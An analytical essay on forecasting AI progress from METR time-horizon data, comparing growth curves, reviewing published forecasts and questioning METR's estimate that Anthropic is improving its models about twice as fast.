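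The choice of models can change the slope of the trend even when every horizon is correct. METR has not published horizons for some prominent models of 2026, and a trend fitted to the rest may fall behind the frontier. Inconsistent dates can change the slope too. In the example, the doubling time would fall from 4 months to 3.4 if the last two models were dated from their developer's first internal use, two months before release, and the others from release. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI guarded against this by repeating its analysis using daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and it reached the same broad conclusions.

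### Exponential growth or something faster

Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to TH1.1. In the simplest, ability rises in a straight line, which makes horizons grow exponentially. In the quadratic curve, ability grows faster over time. Growth under a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. Moss scored each curve by adding up the log-probabilities it assigned to results left out of its fit. The four scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered no real difference.

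The forecasts differ a great deal. The table gives average dates for two 50% horizons, with 95% credible intervals. Some forecasters have associated the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
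| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon, because the second forecast runs more than ten doublings past the first. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right. The straight line's interval for 125 years covers 28 months, but allowing for any of the three growing curves widens the range to July 2028 through October 2033. That range still leaves out the saturating curve and the errors in human times, which Moss treated as known.

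Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The data barely changed the date implied by the starting assumptions.

METR found that an exponential fit the longer record, covering models released between early 2019 and March 2025, far better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Kwa made a similar argument in reply to Moss, saying he expected that with the data back to GPT-2, the best fits would be the exponential and a power law that grows only slightly faster.

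When Moss refitted the curves to both suites together, their scores differed by at most about three points, so the older data did not settle which curve fits best. METR's reasons also do not rule out the alternatives that matter most now. A straight line in minutes is a weak alternative to test against for anything that has grown from seconds to hours, and METR did not test a trend that breaks around 2024. A ceiling is hard to estimate, which is a good reason not to forecast one from these data, but that difficulty is little evidence about whether growth will slow.

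Epoch AI's comparison is a better guide for forecasters because it tested prediction directly. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each dataset, predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. On METR's horizons, Epoch AI's own capabilities index and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several accelerating curves came close, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. A fourth index, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have recently trained them for, or because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

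An exponential is therefore a reasonable default for the next year. Over ten more doublings, the forecast mostly reflects the choice of curve.

### Forecasts that have met some results

In January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. She reasoned that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but raised her median because growth might have sped up. On 5 March, after Opus 4.6 had come out, she changed her guess to over 100 hours.

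The two forecasts closely match different rows of METR's January table. A horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to 21 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, to 42 hours (near her 80th percentile) if it doubled every 131 days, and to about 116 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Two forecasters who agreed on every horizon could have made forecasts that differed more than fivefold because they started their trend lines in different years.

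If the "about a work week" reported by The Information means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the best agents measured by November had passed Cotra's first median but were well short of her second guess. In an informal poll of METR staff, with ten to twelve answers per question, respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. None of these forecasts can be scored with confidence, because so few of TH2's long tasks have measured human times.

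Other forecasters expected a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* doubted that reinforcement learning could keep growing at its recent pace for much more than another year, and guessed that doubling times would start to lengthen in 2026 or 2027, perhaps returning to seven months. The November estimate of the doubling time has an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, which excludes seven. However, a line fitted over several years could hide a slowdown in the last few months, and the forecast extends into 2027. Greenblatt, by contrast, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

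A naive extrapolation from 40 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, reaches 200 hours at the end of July 2027. With the ends of METR's interval for the doubling time, the date becomes mid-April or early November 2027. If the human times for the long tasks are all off by a factor of 3.4 in the same direction, which three timed tasks can't rule out, the date moves another six months earlier or later. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had earlier extended a four-month doubling time, "irresponsibly" by its author's description, and arrived at 167 hours by the end of 2027. The November 2026 figures would bring that forward to about July 2027.

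All of these dates apply to METR's mix of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts a forecast by more than eight months. The author also thinks horizons are shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, so a forecast based on the suite can be too late for easy-to-check software tasks and too early for typical work at those companies.

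Some forecasters have moved away from horizons for this reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to predict when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. They found it unclear which horizon would correspond to that point, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagreed strongly about how far growth would exceed an exponential. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI, and they estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles. Uplift is closer to the outcome they care about, but it also has to be measured, and the forecast still depends on the choice of curve.

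### Progress at Anthropic since October 2025

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of horizons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

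Based partly on interviews and internal data, METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI itself causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Lewis's objection about unequal steps applies here, because an uneven scale could make steady progress appear to speed up by a factor of 1.9. This would happen if a unit near the top of the index represented about half as much progress as a unit lower down.

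Such a stretch could appear in an index when hard new benchmarks replace easy old ones. Suppose a generation of models raises the score on a new benchmark from 27% to 73%, a gain of two logits. If the benchmark's slope is 1, the index rises by two units. If the fit wrongly puts the slope at 0.53, because too few models have taken both this benchmark and the older ones, the index rises by 3.8. Saturated benchmarks can also distort the index. A rise from 95% to 98% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 72%, so a few questions can produce a lot of apparent progress. Faulty questions that no model can pass instead hide progress near the top. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, but saturation alone doesn't determine the direction of the error.

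A stretched scale should also affect other developers whose models pass through the same range. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would then roughly indicate how much of the change they share, and something specific to Anthropic would have to explain the rest. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than others do. But if Anthropic's newest models are also further up the scale than anyone else's, the stretch would affect them more, and this comparison can't separate that effect from a cause specific to Anthropic.

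The shape of the change is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could show a single step with no later change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models were included. The unreleased models do make a pure step less likely, but a jump plus a moderate acceleration remains possible, and it would imply slower progress from here than a doubled rate would.

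dprkay raises another possibility, that indexes of this kind tend toward straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do. Such a tendency would conceal a real acceleration, so it is no explanation for a false one.

Time horizons show little sign of a change this large. On TH1.1, the January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 2.9 months. Progress 1.9 times as fast would have reduced it to about 1.5 months, below the lower end of the November estimate's interval. The comparison is rough because the November estimate covers several developers and harder tasks, and because a trend line that includes earlier years averages out part of any recent acceleration.

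Two kinds of evidence would avoid the problem of an uneven scale. One is the lead between developers in calendar time. If Anthropic used to reach each score three months after a competitor and now reached it three months before, stretching the index could not have produced that change, although the lead would show only relative speed. The other is the amount of computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Computing power has a real unit, and stretching the index would not change how much of it is needed to reach the same level of performance. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, which usually measure this, but Anthropic had them redacted. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration at Anthropic, but an uneven scale, a jump or chance could account for much of the difference between 1.4 and 1.9.

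That difference grows when forecasters build on it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms alone have doubled the overall pace, they must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In her simple model, researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so labor must have sped up by the square of that, roughly six to nine times. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4 times, the same formulas have algorithms improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and labor speeding up about threefold. Cotra allows for wide uncertainty, and she raises her estimate of the labor speed-up to perhaps tenfold today because of diminishing returns. Her warning that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year depends on this acceleration compounding.

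### What to publish with a forecast

News coverage such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified METR's estimate to "around twice as quickly". Forecasters can't prevent that, but they can publish an interval that accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR's bootstrap resamples only existing tasks, so its intervals don't allow for a change in the task mix like the one in January. Fitting the trend separately to each version of the suite, to cheap and costly tasks, and to public and private tasks would give a range that better reflects the uncertainty. Each fit should use the same tasks for every model where possible, so that shared errors largely cancel.

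Claims about acceleration also need to be checked on more than one scale. Log horizons, Rasch abilities and plain success rates on a fixed set of tasks can make the same results look different, as when a model crosses the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. If progress speeds up on all of them, the claim doesn't depend on one choice of units, though a shared distortion is still possible. Forecasters can avoid some of this by predicting events instead of rates. For example, people can check the forecast "An agent will pass half of TH2's tasks longer than 100 hours by June 2027" without deciding what a unit of capability is.

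A forecast should also give the date when agents' horizons will exceed what its task suite can reliably measure. METR stopped trusting TH1.1 above 16 hours, about half the length of its longest task. The same proportion of TH2's longest task is 107 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would reach 107 hours in late April 2027, or between mid-February and mid-June at the ends of METR's interval. Unless METR has added longer tasks by then, horizons above 107 hours should enter the trend as lower bounds. A forecaster who announces this rule beforehand is less likely to mistake the suite's limit for a slowdown in AI.
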